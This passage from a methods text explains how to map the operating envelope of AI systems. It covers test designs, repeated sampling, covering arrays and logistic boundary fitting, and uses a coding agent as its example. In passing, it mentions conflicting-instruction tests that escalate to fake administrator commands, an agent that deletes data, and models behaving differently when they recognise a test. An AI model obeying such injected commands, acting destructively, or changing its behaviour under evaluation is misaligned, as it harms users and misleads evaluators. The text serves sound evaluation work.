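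Golsefid recorded the severity each test achieved, which was not always the severity requested from the generator. For most families, Golsefid measured severity as the share of characters that changed, 1 − 2M/T, where M is the number of matching characters and T is the combined length of the two texts. If a 200-character problem grows to 300 characters and keeps all its original text, its severity is 1 − 400/500 = 0.2. Conflicting instructions had their own scale, from a mild suggestion to a command that claims an administrator's authority. A tester could control noise more directly by replacing a set share of the words.

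The study adds two measures to accuracy. *Stability* is accuracy weighted by how much the text changed. If a model gets a test of severity 0.1 right and one of severity 0.5 wrong, its accuracy is 50% but its stability is 0.1/0.6, or 17%. When stability is far below accuracy, failures are concentrated where the text changed most. The *collapse point* is the lowest level at which accuracy drops below 80% of the model's accuracy on the original problems. No model collapsed under rewording or changes of layout. The table gives the collapse points for the other five families.

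| | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini | Phi-4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on original problems | 98% | 94% | 89% | 72% |
| Noise | none | none | none | level 2 |
| Irrelevant sentences | none | none | level 1 | none |
| Padding | none | none | level 3 | none |
| Conflicting instructions | level 5 | level 5 | level 2 | level 4 |
| Unanswerable question | level 3 | level 3 | level 3 | level 5 |

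Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini were five points apart on the original problems, but GPT-4o mini's accuracy also collapsed when irrelevant sentences or padding were added. All four models had trouble with conflicting instructions. They correctly handled 92% to 95% of questions with missing information. When a question rested on an impossible premise, three of them identified the problem in only 7% or 8% of cases and otherwise calculated an answer. Phi-4-mini, the weakest at maths, identified it in 47%. These were small or older models, so the figures are weak evidence about today's best ones, but a single accuracy score would not have shown the differences between families.

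The collapse points are less suitable as the edge of an operating envelope. By this definition, Phi-4-mini collapsed only below 58% accuracy, whereas o4-mini collapsed below 78%, a level Phi-4-mini never reached even on the original problems. A relative limit is reasonable for comparing how fast models degrade, but a firm that can tolerate one failure in 20 needs an absolute limit, because its users are affected by how often the system fails rather than how far its accuracy has dropped.

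The five levels of unanswerable question are also different kinds of question, such as those about a future value or an invented entity. They have no natural order, so a collapse at level 3 doesn't mean the model was safe up to level 2 and unsafe beyond. When Golsefid combined all the families in one graph, accuracy dropped sharply at level 5, mainly because that level contained the impossible premises. A tester who read the graph as a steady increase in stress would see a boundary that results largely from how the levels were numbered.

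### Repeating a run at one setting

A language model can give different answers to the same prompt because it chooses each token partly at random. Even at a *temperature* of zero, which is meant to remove this randomness, the output can change depending on how the provider processes requests together. Garcia-Lorite and Merino therefore treat each answer as one draw from a distribution. They fix the model, prompt and settings, start a fresh session for every run, group answers that mean the same thing, and calculate each group's share of the total.

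In one experiment, Garcia-Lorite and Merino asked a model for the best music album ever. It named only two albums, in both 50 and 300 runs. When the user first said they disliked the more popular one, the model named seven different albums in 50 runs and 11 in 300. The additional albums were rare, so the main pattern barely changed. Garcia-Lorite and Merino conclude that no single number of runs suits every case.

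The number of runs needed depends largely on the rarest outcome that matters. An outcome with a probability of 1% has a 61% chance of never appearing in 50 runs and a 5% chance of never appearing in 300. As a rule of thumb, a tester needs about 3/p runs for a 95% chance of seeing an outcome of probability p at least once. For the agent that deletes data once in 1,000 runs, that is about 3,000 runs.

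Repeating one task many times gives a precise result for that task only. If a tester uses m tasks and runs each one r times, the variance of the average pass rate is

B/m + W/(mr)

where B is the variance between the tasks' true pass rates and W is the average variance between repeats of the same task. Suppose that the average pass rate is 90%, B is 0.04 and W is 0.05. With 100 tasks run once each, the standard error is 3 percentage points. With ten tasks run ten times each, it is 6.7 points, although the number of runs is the same. Different tasks are therefore the better investment for a map. Repeating a few of them is still worthwhile, because it shows whether the agent always fails on certain bugs or occasionally fails on all of them.

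The music experiment also showed that the way a system receives information, a factor that is easy to miss, can matter as much as the information itself. Garcia-Lorite and Merino usually stated the user's dislike in one message and asked the question in the next, and the model sometimes recommended the disliked album. When they put both in one message, or put the dislike in an uploaded file, it never did so in 300 runs.

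### How a weak set-up misplaces the limit

Each elicitation technique is a set-up factor. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* (July 2025) lists prompting the model to plan, giving it tools such as a command line, choosing the best of several candidate answers, using a scaffold (a program that guides the model through repeated steps), and having several copies of the model criticise each other. The number of candidates and the number of copies are numerical factors, and the other techniques are categorical.

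Under the protocol, researchers have to establish a baseline, plan their analysis and run a pilot study. They also have to fix obvious failures, such as an agent that misuses its tools, and report changes that didn't help. In a mapping project, the pilot can show which set-up choices affect the result enough to vary in the main test. AISI also links set-ups to types of attacker, who differ in skill, expertise and access to computing power. A separate capability limit for each plausible type of attacker is more useful than one limit for an unspecified user.

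The measured limit can depend heavily on the token budget. AISI estimated that, with 2.5 million tokens per task, a leading model had an 80% chance of completing a cybersecurity task that would take a skilled human about two hours. With 50 million tokens, that task length rose to about 14 hours. The longest tasks need the most tokens, so a small budget cuts them off first. No model completed *The Last Ones*, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, with fewer than 30 million tokens. A tester who capped every run at 2.5 million tokens would have mistaken the effect of the budget for a limit of the model.

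The benefit of a larger token budget depends on the task. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, McFadyen and colleagues measured an average gain of 12 points from increasing the budget from 64,000 tokens to 5 million. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software tasks, going from 16 million to 30 million added only 0.3 points, partly because the usual budget was already large. Feedback also mattered on the expert questions, where repeated attempts added 25 points when the model learned whether each answer was right and 9 points when it didn't. An attacker who can see whether a break-in worked gets this kind of feedback, so a test that withholds it may put the danger limit too high.

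A weak set-up is still useful for some purposes. AISI keeps the cap of 2.5 million tokens in one series of tests because, without the cap, models succeed too often for AISI to calculate a time limit. The cap makes successive models comparable. The figures show a trend, but AISI acknowledges that they understate what the models can do.

Tuning the set-up on the tasks used for the final results would make the model look better than it is. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science suggests exploring with two to five tasks, tuning on 70% to 80% of the rest and reserving 20% to 30% for the final test. That split would leave too few tasks to map many settings. The Network adds that the absolute number of tasks matters more than the percentage, so a firm with 1,000 past bugs could tune on 100 and keep 900 for the final test. The final set-up should also resemble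 ordinary use, since a model may behave differently when it recognises a test.

### A factor table for the coding agent

The firm's tester plans to use bugs that the engineers have already fixed as the tasks, so each task has a known correct solution.

| Group | Factor | Type | Levels | How the tester sets or measures it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Length of report | Numerical | 200, 2,000 or 20,000 words | Adds extracts from system logs |
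| Input | Language | Category | English, German or Japanese | Translates the same report |
| Input | Noise | Numerical, measured after editing | About 0%, 5% or 15% of words misspelled | Counts misspellings in the finished report |
| Input | Ambiguity | Numerical, measured after editing | 0, 1 or 2 necessary details missing | Has two engineers check the finished report |
| Task | Difficulty | Numerical | 1, 3 or 10 files | Counts the files changed in the engineers' own fix |
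| Task | Permitted solution | Category | Exists or does not exist | Forbids changes that every correct fix requires |
| Set-up | Tools | Category | Edit files; also run tests; also use the internet | Changes the agent's permissions |
| Set-up | Token budget | Numerical | 0.5, 2.5 or 12.5 million | Stops the run at the limit |
| Set-up | Prompt | Category | The firm's usual prompt or a tuned one | Tunes it on separate bugs |
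| Set-up | Attempts | Numerical | 1 or 3 | Lets the agent submit again |
| Model | Version | Category | Current or next | Records the provider and date |

For each run, the tester records whether the fix passes tests the agent cannot see, how many existing functions it breaks, and which milestones the agent reaches: finding the faulty file, reproducing the bug and writing a fix. When no permitted solution exists, the agent passes only by stopping and explaining why. The tester also records the agent's most harmful action in the run, whether or not the fix worked.

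The firm requires the agent to pass at least 95% of runs at every setting inside the envelope, and to take a seriously harmful action in no more than one run in 1,000 across the whole envelope. About 3,000 runs without a seriously harmful action would be enough to support the limit on harmful actions with 95% confidence, provided the runs were typical of the work the agent will receive.

The table allows 34,992 combinations of levels. At 100 runs each, a full grid would take about 3.5 million runs.

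## Testing combinations of conditions with few runs

Testing the coding agent on a full grid would take too many runs, so the firm's tester has to choose which combinations of levels to run based on the aim. The tester can use a *factorial design* to estimate how much each condition raises or lowers the pass rate. If the aim is to find combinations that make the agent fail, a *covering array* takes far fewer tests.

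### Running half of the combinations

A *full factorial design* includes every combination of levels. Suppose the tester starts with four of the agent's factors at two levels each. The bug report is short or long, the agent can or cannot run tests, the instruction is clear or ambiguous, and a permitted solution exists or does not. The full design then has 16 conditions.

A *fractional factorial design* tests only a planned part of the full set of combinations. For a half-fraction with four factors, the tester codes each factor's two levels as −1 and +1, lists the eight combinations of the first three factors, and sets the fourth factor in each combination to the product of the other three. For example, a long report (+1), no tools (−1) and a clear instruction (−1) multiply to +1, so the fourth factor is +1 and the bug in that condition has no permitted solution. *Fractional Factorial Designs*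 (Rocke, 2025) describes the same plan for a chemical product whose stability may depend on temperature and three concentrations.

The pass rates below are again invented, and stopping counts as a pass when no permitted solution exists.

| Condition | A: long report | B: tools | C: ambiguous instruction | D: no permitted solution | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | − | − | − | − | 64% |
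| 2 | + | − | − | + | 46% |
| 3 | − | + | − | + | 72% |
| 4 | + | + | − | − | 58% |
| 5 | − | − | + | + | 30% |
| 6 | + | − | + | − | 40% |
| 7 | − | + | + | − | 66% |
| 8 | + | + | + | + | 24% |

The *main effect* of a factor is the average pass rate at its + level minus the average at its − level. The four conditions with a long report average 42% and the four with a short one average 58%, so long reports lower the pass rate by 16 points. Tools raise it by 10 points, ambiguity lowers it by 20, and the lack of a permitted solution lowers it by 14. These comparisons are fair because each group of four includes both levels of every other factor equally often.

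### What the missing half hides

Multiplying columns A and B gives + in conditions 1, 4, 5 and 8, and multiplying columns C and D gives + in the same four. Comparing those conditions with the rest therefore gives the sum of two interactions, A with B and C with D. Statisticians call this *aliasing* or confounding, and NIST's *Confounding (also called aliasing)* describes it as a drawback of using a fraction of the full design. The half-fraction also aliases AC with BD and AD with BC. Each main effect is aliased with the interaction of the other three factors, which testers usually assume is small.

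In the table, conditions 1, 4, 5 and 8 average 44% and the others 56%, a difference of −12 points. Tools may help less with long reports, or ambiguity may do more harm when no permitted solution exists. More runs of the same eight conditions would make the estimated difference more precise but wouldn't show which explanation is right.

The tester can settle this by adding two new conditions, keeping the report short and the tools off, and comparing all four combinations of ambiguity and solution. Conditions 1 and 5 already supply the other two. Suppose the pass rate is 56% with ambiguity alone and 62% with the lack of a permitted solution alone. The two problems then lower the pass rate from 64% by 8 and 2 points separately but by 34 points together, so the interaction is between them. This check needs more runs than the original comparison. With 20 runs per condition, its standard error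 would be about 11 points, nearly as large as the 12-point interaction. With 100 runs per condition, it would be about 5 points.

### The case against changing one factor at a time

Many testers would instead measure a baseline and then change one factor at a time, which takes five conditions. With the same figures, they would predict 48% for all four changes together, but the half-fraction shows 24%. They would also conclude that the lack of a permitted solution hardly matters, because it lowers the result by only 2 points when the instruction is clear.

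One-at-a-time testing is also less precise. With 160 runs, the half-fraction has 20 runs per condition, and each main effect compares 80 runs with 80. At a pass rate near 0.5, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.25/80 + 0.25/80) ≈ 0.08

Changing one factor at a time puts 32 runs in each of the five conditions, so each comparison is between two groups of 32 runs and has a standard error of 0.125. The tester would need 400 runs with this design to match the half-fraction's standard error. Moving some runs to the baseline, which every comparison uses, reduces the standard error only to about 0.12.

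In *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?*, Sengupta (2026) tested five published improvements on small language models in 16 of their 32 possible combinations, training each combination twice with different random starting points. The response was loss, a measure of prediction error, so lower is better. Adding one improvement, a gate on the model's attention layers, to the plain baseline cut loss by 0.019, so someone who tested each change alone would have kept it. But across the 16 combinations, the gate raised loss by 0.002 on average, well within the margin of error of 0.004.

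The other four improvements each lowered loss by 0.02 to 0.10 on average, and the largest interaction was 0.012. Most of the gains were therefore roughly additive, and the interactions mattered mainly for the smaller gains. Sengupta notes that the design cannot separate two-factor interactions from three-factor ones, and that repeating the runs does not help.

### When a fraction saves anything

A half-fraction is more precise than one-at-a-time testing, but no more precise than a full factorial with the same number of runs. If 160 runs were spread over all 16 conditions, each condition would get 10, and every main effect would still compare 80 runs with 80. Chen (2026) proves a general version of this in *The precision of fractional factorial designs under randomization*. A fraction has more runs in each condition but fewer conditions to average over, and the usual estimate of variance is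 the same on average.

A fraction therefore reduces the number of conditions rather than the number of runs. This is useful in a wind tunnel, where staff have to change the hardware for each condition. For a language model, a new condition may only need a different line in a configuration file. In that case the full factorial is better because it removes the aliasing without adding runs. *Are LLMs Vulnerable to Preference-Undermining Attacks (PUA)?* (2026) crossed two versions of the system prompt with four optional manipulative styles in the user's message, and ran all 32 combinations on the same tasks. Fractions make more sense when someone has to write or check each condition by hand, or when there are so many factors that even one run of each combination is too many.

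A full factorial with no repeats can give precise estimates of main effects, but the tester can estimate the random variation between runs only by assuming that some high-order interactions are negligible. *An Experimental Design Approach to Evaluating Agentic AI's Autonomous Model Discovery* (2026), for example, crosses six factors, including the agent and its reasoning effort, in 144 combinations and runs each one once.

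A partial design can also include factors with more than two levels. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) tested 167 configurations of a system that looks up documents before answering. These were enough to estimate all 28 two-factor interactions among the system's eight design choices, but some estimates are much less precise than others because some combinations appeared only once and others seven times.

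*Common Test Designs*, from the Pentagon office that oversees operational testing (DOT&E), recommends full factorials for about three to five factors and fractional factorials for more. It describes combinatorial designs, which include covering arrays, as an efficient way to look for problems. The table compares the options for ten factors with two levels each.

| Design | Conditions | What the tester learns |
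|---|---|---|
| Full factorial | 1,024 | Every main effect and interaction |
| Larger fraction | 128 | Main effects and two-factor interactions, if higher ones are negligible |
| Smaller fraction | 32 | Main effects, with two-factor interactions aliased with one another |
| Two-way covering array | 6 | Whether any pair of levels causes a consistent failure |

### Covering every pair in six tests

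A two-way covering array is a list of tests in which every pair of levels, for every two factors, appears at least once. Ten two-level factors form 45 pairs with four combinations each, or 180 in all. These six tests cover all of them:

| Test | F1 | F2 | F3 | F4 | F5 | F6 | F7 | F8 | F9 | F10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | − | − | − | − | − | − | − | − | − | − |
| 2 | + | + | + | + | + | + | − | − | − | − |
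| 3 | + | + | + | − | − | − | + | + | + | − |
| 4 | + | − | − | + | + | − | + | + | − | + |
| 5 | − | + | − | + | − | + | + | − | + | + |
| 6 | − | − | + | − | + | + | − | + | + | + |

The first test sets every factor to −, which gives every pair of factors the combination −−. In the other five tests, each factor is set to + in a different set of three. There are ten such sets, so the design can handle up to ten factors. Any two of these sets overlap, so every pair of factors has the combination ++ in at least one test. Each of the two sets also contains a test that the other lacks, which gives +− and −+.

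Five tests are too few to cover every pair of settings for ten two-level factors. Hiess and Kampel (2025), in *Determining Covering Array Numbers via Balanced Covering Arrays*, give the rule that the minimum number of tests for k two-level factors is the smallest N for which k is no larger than the number of ways to choose ⌈N/2⌉ items from N − 1. Five tests can therefore cover at most four factors, while six can cover up to ten.

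Covering larger combinations takes more tests, but still far fewer than the full set. Hiess and Kampel proved that covering every combination of three factors takes 18 tests for 17 to 20 two-level factors, although 20 such factors have over a million combinations. Adding levels increases the number of tests more than adding factors does. According to NIST, the number of tests grows roughly as vᵗ log n, where v is the number of levels, t the number of factors in each covered combination and n the total number of factors. For pairs, doubling the levels therefore roughly quadruples the tests. The coding agent's 11 factors have two or three levels each, and 15 tests are enough to cover every pair.

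### Why coverage does not give a failure rate

Suppose the agent fails whenever F1 and F2 are both at +. Tests 2 and 3 then fail, which is 33% of the array. If the cause is F1 and F10 instead, only test 4 fails, which is 17%. Either pair would cause failures in 25% of the full set of 1,024 combinations. In real use, if each of the two conditions occurred independently in 5% of tasks, the failure rate would be 0.25%. The share of failed tests depends on how the tester built the array, so it doesn't measure how often users meet the problem.

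A failure also does not show which combination caused it. If only test 4 fails and a single pair of levels caused the failure, it could be any of the 15 pairs that appear only in that test. The tester has to run more tests to find out which.

Covering arrays come from software testing, where the same input usually gives the same result. With a language model, a pair of levels might cause failure only 20% of the time, so a single run would miss the problem 80% of the time. Running the test 14 times would give a 96% chance of seeing at least one failure.

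### Lanus and Freeman's case for combinatorial testing

In *Combinatorial Testing Applications for Artificial Intelligence Metacognition*, Lanus and Freeman argue that combinations of features are the natural unit for describing an AI system's operating envelope, because machine-learning models learn how those combinations relate to an output. If one feature were enough to predict the answer, there would usually be no need for AI. They propose estimating the envelope from the share of possible feature combinations that appear in the training data. In their example of four animals described by three yes-or-no features, the data contain 10 of the 12 possible pairs of feature values, or 83%. The two missing pairs are having hair but not bearing live young, and living in the ocean but not bearing live young.

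The same count can compare two settings. Lanus and Freeman describe a model for aerial images of planes that did worse when it was trained on images from Southern California and used in Northern California. A model trained in the north and used in the south showed no drop. The northern images covered 10% more of the pairs in the southern set than the southern images covered of the pairs in the northern set. In another experiment, retraining with a few images chosen to fill gaps in coverage worked better than adding the same number at random.

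These results support using coverage to decide what to test, but they are a weak basis for drawing a boundary. The California example is a single pair of datasets, and other differences between the regions could explain the drop. Lanus and Freeman acknowledge that including unimportant features or leaving out important ones makes the coverage figure misleading, and that basic coverage records whether a combination appears, not how often. A firm using a commercial language model normally cannot inspect the training data, but it can still calculate how much of its own intended envelope its tests cover.

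### Do most failures involve only a few factors?

Two-way coverage is most useful if failures usually depend on one or two factors, as they often do in ordinary software. Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues (2009) report that about 40% of failures in a web server came from a single value, such as an overlong file name. Another 30% involved two values together, and almost 90% in total involved three or fewer. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* describes similar patterns in other applications and reports no known failure that involved more than six factors. The agency recommends covering combinations of four to six factors when a failure would be serious, because testing only pairs would miss too many failures.

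*Number of Interactions Involved in Software Failures*, a summary of six studies, describes this evidence as suggestive but not conclusive. One reason for caution is that the studies could count only failures somebody had found, and a failure that needs seven exact settings is unlikely to turn up.

The structure of code may explain this pattern. SBA Research (2019), an Austrian research centre, compared the failure data with 7,685 conditional statements in aircraft software and found that the number of factors per failure was distributed similarly to the number of conditions per statement. If an instruction runs only when altitude is zero and volume is low, a bug in it can cause a failure only when both conditions hold. A neural network has no such hand-written conditions, so this explanation gives no reason to expect the same pattern there, and the assumption needs to be tested directly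 on AI systems.

### Learner-style English combined with typing errors

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Individual and Combined Effects of Synthetic ESL-Style and Typographical Variation*, ran a two-factor design on four language models and six benchmarks. Software rewrote the questions to imitate English learners with one of eight first languages, added typing errors at one of three rates, or did both. The table shows accuracy on school maths problems for the Arabic-based rewriting and the highest error rate. The last column is the original score minus the two separate losses.

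| Model | Original | Learner style | Typing errors | Both | Both, predicted by adding losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 96.8% | 71.7% | 91.0% | 64.6% | 65.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 95.5% | 69.6% | 88.9% | 62.5% | 63.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 87.2% | 60.2% | 68.1% | 44.0% | 41.1% |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 76.9% | 54.5% | 58.1% | 37.2% | 35.7% |

All four predictions are within three points, so there is little interaction here. The losses were less additive on other benchmarks. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, LLaMA's combined loss was 11 points smaller than the sum of the separate losses, perhaps because a score close to guessing can't fall much further. In multi-turn conversations scored from 0 to 5, DeepSeek's combined loss was 0.15 points larger than the sum, and Qwen's was 0.12 points smaller.

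Some of the losses reflect damage to the questions rather than the models' abilities. Human raters judged that only 63% of sampled questions kept their meaning and key information at the highest rate of typing errors, and 60% to 73% did after the learner-style rewriting. A model cannot be expected to solve a maths problem that has lost one of its numbers. A tester who combines several changes to an input should check that it keeps its meaning and key information.

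### Image and text changes that fail only together

The effects of changes to a request can add up on average even when individual requests fail unexpectedly. In *M3-Test*, Wan and Wang (2026) tested four models that answer questions about images. They changed the image in five ways, such as blurring it, and the question in five ways, such as adding typing errors, each at four strengths. This gave 40 single changes and 400 combinations for each of 1,500 questions, or about 2.6 million answers across the four models.

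Wan and Wang then selected the questions that a model answered correctly in their original form and under all 40 single changes. For the two Qwen models, 26% and 29% of these questions failed under at least one combination. But only about 0.5% of the individual combined tests failed, and this is the rate that applies to a user who sends one distorted request. When Wan and Wang repeated the failed runs, about 90% failed again, compared with fewer than 1% of similar runs that had passed, so random variation explains little of the result.

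Testing only the strongest changes would have missed some failures. Of the questions that also passed all 25 combinations at maximum strength, 11% to 14% failed at some weaker setting. Each strength used a freshly generated distortion, so a mild one could damage a word or detail that a severe one had left intact.

Wan and Wang also compared methods of choosing 25 combinations per question. The figures are the share of vulnerable questions each method found for the two Qwen models.

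| Method | Vulnerable questions found |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 43–44% |
| Two-way covering arrays | 53–57% |
| Strongest changes first | 65–68% |
| Combinations that had most often broken other models | 80% |

The covering arrays did poorly because Wan and Wang treated the type of image change, its strength, the type of text change and its strength as four separate factors. A failure that occurs only when a mild blur is combined with one particular level of typing errors then involves all four factors, and a two-way array may not include that combination. If the 20 image versions formed one factor and the 20 text versions another, the same failure would involve only two factors, but covering every pair would take all 400 tests. The number of factors in a failure therefore depends partly on how the tester defines them.

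### Predicting three changes from tests of two

*TESTIFAI* (Arif, Botoeva and Hartung, 2026) tested the assumption more directly by using tests of one and two changes to predict the effect of three or four simultaneous changes. Arif and colleagues tested four image-recognition systems and one language model that judges whether two questions mean the same thing. Three kinds of change with six levels each, including no change, gave 216 combinations. They ran the 91 with at most two changes and trained a statistical model called a random forest on the results to predict the other 125.

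If the changes acted independently, the tester could multiply their success rates, so rates of 90%, 80% and 70% under three separate changes would give about 50% under all three. The random forest can also learn from pairs of changes whose combined success rate differs from this product. Its overall error was below 7%, and the method saved at least 58% of the model's test runs. With four kinds of change, the same approach needs only 171 of 1,296 combinations.

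The predictions were worst when all three changes were moderate to severe, which is where accuracy matters most for an envelope map. The error in the average success rate there reached 11 points. Arif and colleagues acknowledge that the method can go wrong when three changes interact in a way that tests of pairs don't reveal, and they found that adding some three-change tests improved the predictions. An error of several points is acceptable for a general picture of robustness, but too large for deciding whether a combination meets a 95% limit. All five systems were small classifiers, so the results may not hold for an agent that works through many steps.

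These studies support the few-factors assumption for average performance but give much less support for relying on it to find rare failures. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) filled question templates with every possible value and found that the language models' failures clustered on a few particular values. Such failures involve few factors, but a tester who tries only three levels of each factor will probably miss them. The rescue-vessel simulation also shows that interactions among three or more factors can matter.

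### A plan for the coding agent

The firm's tester can use both kinds of design. With two levels for each of the 11 factors, 128 of the 2,048 combinations are enough to separate all main effects and two-factor interactions. Testing ten different bugs in each condition takes 1,280 runs and gives each main effect a standard error of at most about 3 percentage points. A 15-test covering array that uses all the levels in the factor table, with 14 runs per test, adds 210 runs to search for failures. The tester should keep the covering array's results out of any estimate of the failure rate. The tester should also try some combinations at random, since neither design is meant to find failures that need three or more exact settings.

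The 128 conditions show which factors matter but not where between two levels the agent begins to fail. With only a short and a long report, the tester cannot tell whether the pass rate falls steadily or drops suddenly near the long end. Once the tester knows which factors matter, it makes sense to drop the others and use the remaining runs to test intermediate levels. Central composite designs, for example, add middle and outer settings to a two-level plan.

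## Fitting a surface to success and failure counts

A *central composite design* adds axial points and a centre point to the corners of a two-level plan. Each axial point sets one factor below or above its middle value and keeps the others at theirs, while the centre point sets every factor to its middle value. For k factors, the design has 2ᵏ + 2k + 1 settings, according to *Central Composite Design Technique* in the manual for Abaqus, an engineering-simulation package. That makes nine settings for two factors (four corners, four axial points and one centre point) and 15 for three.

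The extra settings let the tester estimate all six coefficients of Box and Wilson's second-degree polynomial. The corners alone aren't enough because both squared terms equal 1 at every corner, so their coefficients can't be separated from the constant. A centre point shows whether the surface is curved, and the axial points show which factor the curvature comes from. Nine settings and six coefficients leave three degrees of freedom for checking the fit.

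Testers often put the axial points 1.41 times as far from the centre as the corner levels. Quality Digest's *Digging Into DOE* explains that this makes the prediction error the same at all points equally far from the centre. For the contract assistant, corners at 5 and 100 pages would put one axial point at minus 15 pages, so the tester can move the corners inwards, to 19 or 86 pages with 2 or 9 instructions. The axial points are then at 5 and 100 pages and at 1 and 10 instructions, and the centre is at about 52 pages and 5 instructions.

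With nine settings instead of 16, each setting gets about 178 of the original 1,600 runs. But the design leaves out the combination of 100 pages and ten instructions, where the assistant does worst. It also needs numerical factors, so the tester has to either repeat the design for each language or assume the surface has the same shape in all of them.

### Why a straight fit to pass rates goes wrong

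The polynomial was made for continuous measurements such as the yield of a chemical process. When fitted to pass rates, it can predict impossible values below 0% or above 100%. For example, the formula fitted earlier to the four corners of the contract grid predicts a pass rate of −15% for 200 pages and ten instructions.

An ordinary least-squares fit also assumes that every run has the same variance. The variance of a single pass/fail run is p(1 − p), where p is the true pass rate, so it is about 25 times as large at a pass rate of 50% as at 99%.

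The percentage scale also exaggerates some interactions. Going from 5 pages to 100 lowers the assistant's pass rate by 2 points with one instruction and 54 points with ten, partly because the percentage scale compresses differences near 100%. *Log-odds* remove this compression. They are the natural logarithm of the odds of success, p/(1 − p), where p is the pass rate. A pass rate of 50% has log-odds of 0, 95% has 2.94 and 99% has 4.60. The extra pages lower the log-odds by 1.1 with one instruction and 3.5 with ten. The interaction remains, but the larger drop is now about three times the smaller one instead of 27 times.

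A *logistic response surface* uses the same polynomial for the log-odds:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + b₁₂x₁x₂ + b₁₁x₁² + b₂₂x₂²

The tester converts a prediction back into a pass rate with p = 1/(1 + e^(−log-odds)), which always lies between 0 and 1. Software finds the coefficients that make the observed passes and failures most probable, which automatically accounts for the unequal variances. If every run on one side of a line passes and every run on the other side fails, the estimates grow without limit because a steeper surface always fits better. To avoid this, the tester needs some settings where some runs pass and others fail.

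### Solving for the 95% boundary

The following coefficients are invented, but they reproduce all 16 pass rates in the contract grid to within two percentage points:

log-odds = 2.2 − 1.2x₁ − 1.3x₂ − 0.6x₁x₂ + 0.4x₁² + 0.1x₂²

As before, x₁ runs from −1 at 5 pages to +1 at 100, and x₂ from −1 at one instruction to +1 at ten. The boundary is where the log-odds equal 2.94. For six instructions, x₂ is 0.11, which leaves a quadratic equation in x₁:

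2.06 − 1.27x₁ + 0.4x₁² = 2.94

Its solutions are x₁ = −0.59 and x₁ = 3.76, or 24 pages and 231 pages. Only the first is a believable boundary. The second exists because the fitted parabola falls and then turns upwards, so the formula predicts that the assistant's success rate will recover on very long contracts.

| Instructions | Boundary from the logistic surface | Boundary from straight-line interpolation |
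|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Beyond 100 pages |
| 3 | 53 pages | 60 pages |
| 6 | 24 pages | 25 pages |
| 10 | 10 pages | 8 pages |

For one instruction, the parabola reaches its minimum within the tested range, at 88 pages, where the predicted pass rate is 96.7%. The predicted rise beyond that length is not evidence that the assistant can handle a single instruction on contracts of any length.

The uncertainty of the boundary depends on how steep the surface is there. Suppose the predicted log-odds near the boundary have a standard error of 0.2. With six instructions, the log-odds fall by 0.037 per page at the boundary, so the boundary's location has a standard error of 0.2/0.037, or about 5 pages. With three instructions, the slope is half as steep, so the standard error is 11 pages. This calculation is a simple case of the *delta method*, which approximates a curved relationship by a straight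 line near the estimate.

### Tasks that share a hidden difficulty

Two contracts of 50 pages can differ in ways that no factor records, such as how clearly the lawyers wrote them. The tester can allow for this by adding a separate shift to the log-odds for each contract:

log-odds = surface + uⱼ

Here uⱼ is the shift for contract j, a *random effect* drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance σ². The software estimates only the variance, because the tester wants to know how much contracts vary, not how hard each one was.

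In such a model, the surface describes a contract of median difficulty. Wherever that contract passes more than half the time, the average pass rate over all contracts is lower, because hard contracts pull the average down more than easy ones, which already pass nearly 100% of the time, can raise it. If the coefficients above described the median contract and σ² were 1, the median contract would need log-odds of 3.36, instead of 2.94, for 95% of all runs to pass, and the boundary at six instructions would move from 24 pages to 14.

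Ignoring shared difficulty also makes results look more precise than they are. Suppose the firm asks 20 questions about each of 50 contracts. If outcomes within a contract have correlation ρ, the variance of the average is 1 + (20 − 1)ρ times what it would be for independent runs. At ρ = 0.1, the 1,000 answers carry only as much information as 345 independent ones. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) cites work by Evan Miller in which correcting for related questions made the standard errors on real benchmarks up to three times larger.

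### Kutomanov's word-replacement test

Kutomanov, an independent researcher, built a test in which each instruction is as simple as possible and applied the statistics above to the results. The model receives a text of random one-syllable nouns and a list of rules, such as "replace every 'lake' with 'stone'". It has to copy the text, changing only what the rules require. A program can compute the correct word at every position, so the test doesn't need a judge. A 20-word text with two rules gives ten pass/fail trials if each rule's target word occurs five times.

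The study put 2,958 requests to GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from July 2024. The texts had 20 to 10,240 words and the lists had 1 to 256 rules. The requests contained 642,430 words that needed replacing, or about 217 per request. The outcomes for these words are far from independent. In about a third of the requests, GPT-4o mini lost its place in the text or stopped early, and the scoring generally counted every later replacement as a failure. One mistake could therefore produce hundreds of failures, so Kutomanov's statistical model gives each request its own random effect.

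Kutomanov first divided each factor into ranges that double in size, such as 5–8 and 9–16 rules, and estimated a separate coefficient for each range. Kutomanov then chose a curve that followed those coefficients, rather than assuming a polynomial. A tester who doesn't know the shape of the decline can do the same, but will need more runs.

| Factor | Fitted effect on the log-odds of a correct replacement |
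|---|---|
| Text length | Little effect up to about 274 words, then −1.6 per doubling near the start of the answer |
| Position in the answer | Little effect at first, then −2.7 per doubling |
| Share of words to replace | About −1 at one word in 16, −9.4 when every word has a rule |
| Number of rules | −0.43 per doubling |
| Rule's place in the list | Almost none for the first eight rules, about −1 for rules 65 to 128 |

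Kutomanov added a variable to the original analysis, the share of words to replace, after noticing that with eight rules, the model got about half the replacements right in a text with eight distinct words but almost all of them right in a longer text with 64. A surface based only on text length and number of rules would not have shown the cause.

The effects of text length and position weren't additive either. Length sets an upper limit on performance at the start of the answer, and position sets a second limit that falls as the answer continues. The log-odds roughly follow the lower of the two, so length matters little late in the answer. A quadratic with a single product term can only approximate this.

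### How the study arrives at 37 or 38 rules

Kutomanov defines the *instruction capacity* as the number of rules that uses up a reserve of log-odds:

1. At the lightest load on every factor, the fitted log-odds for the median request are 18.81.
2. For 95% of replacements to be correct across all requests, the median request needs 4.97. Without variation between requests it would need 2.94, but the estimated variance is 5.9.
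3. The difference, 13.84, is the reserve.
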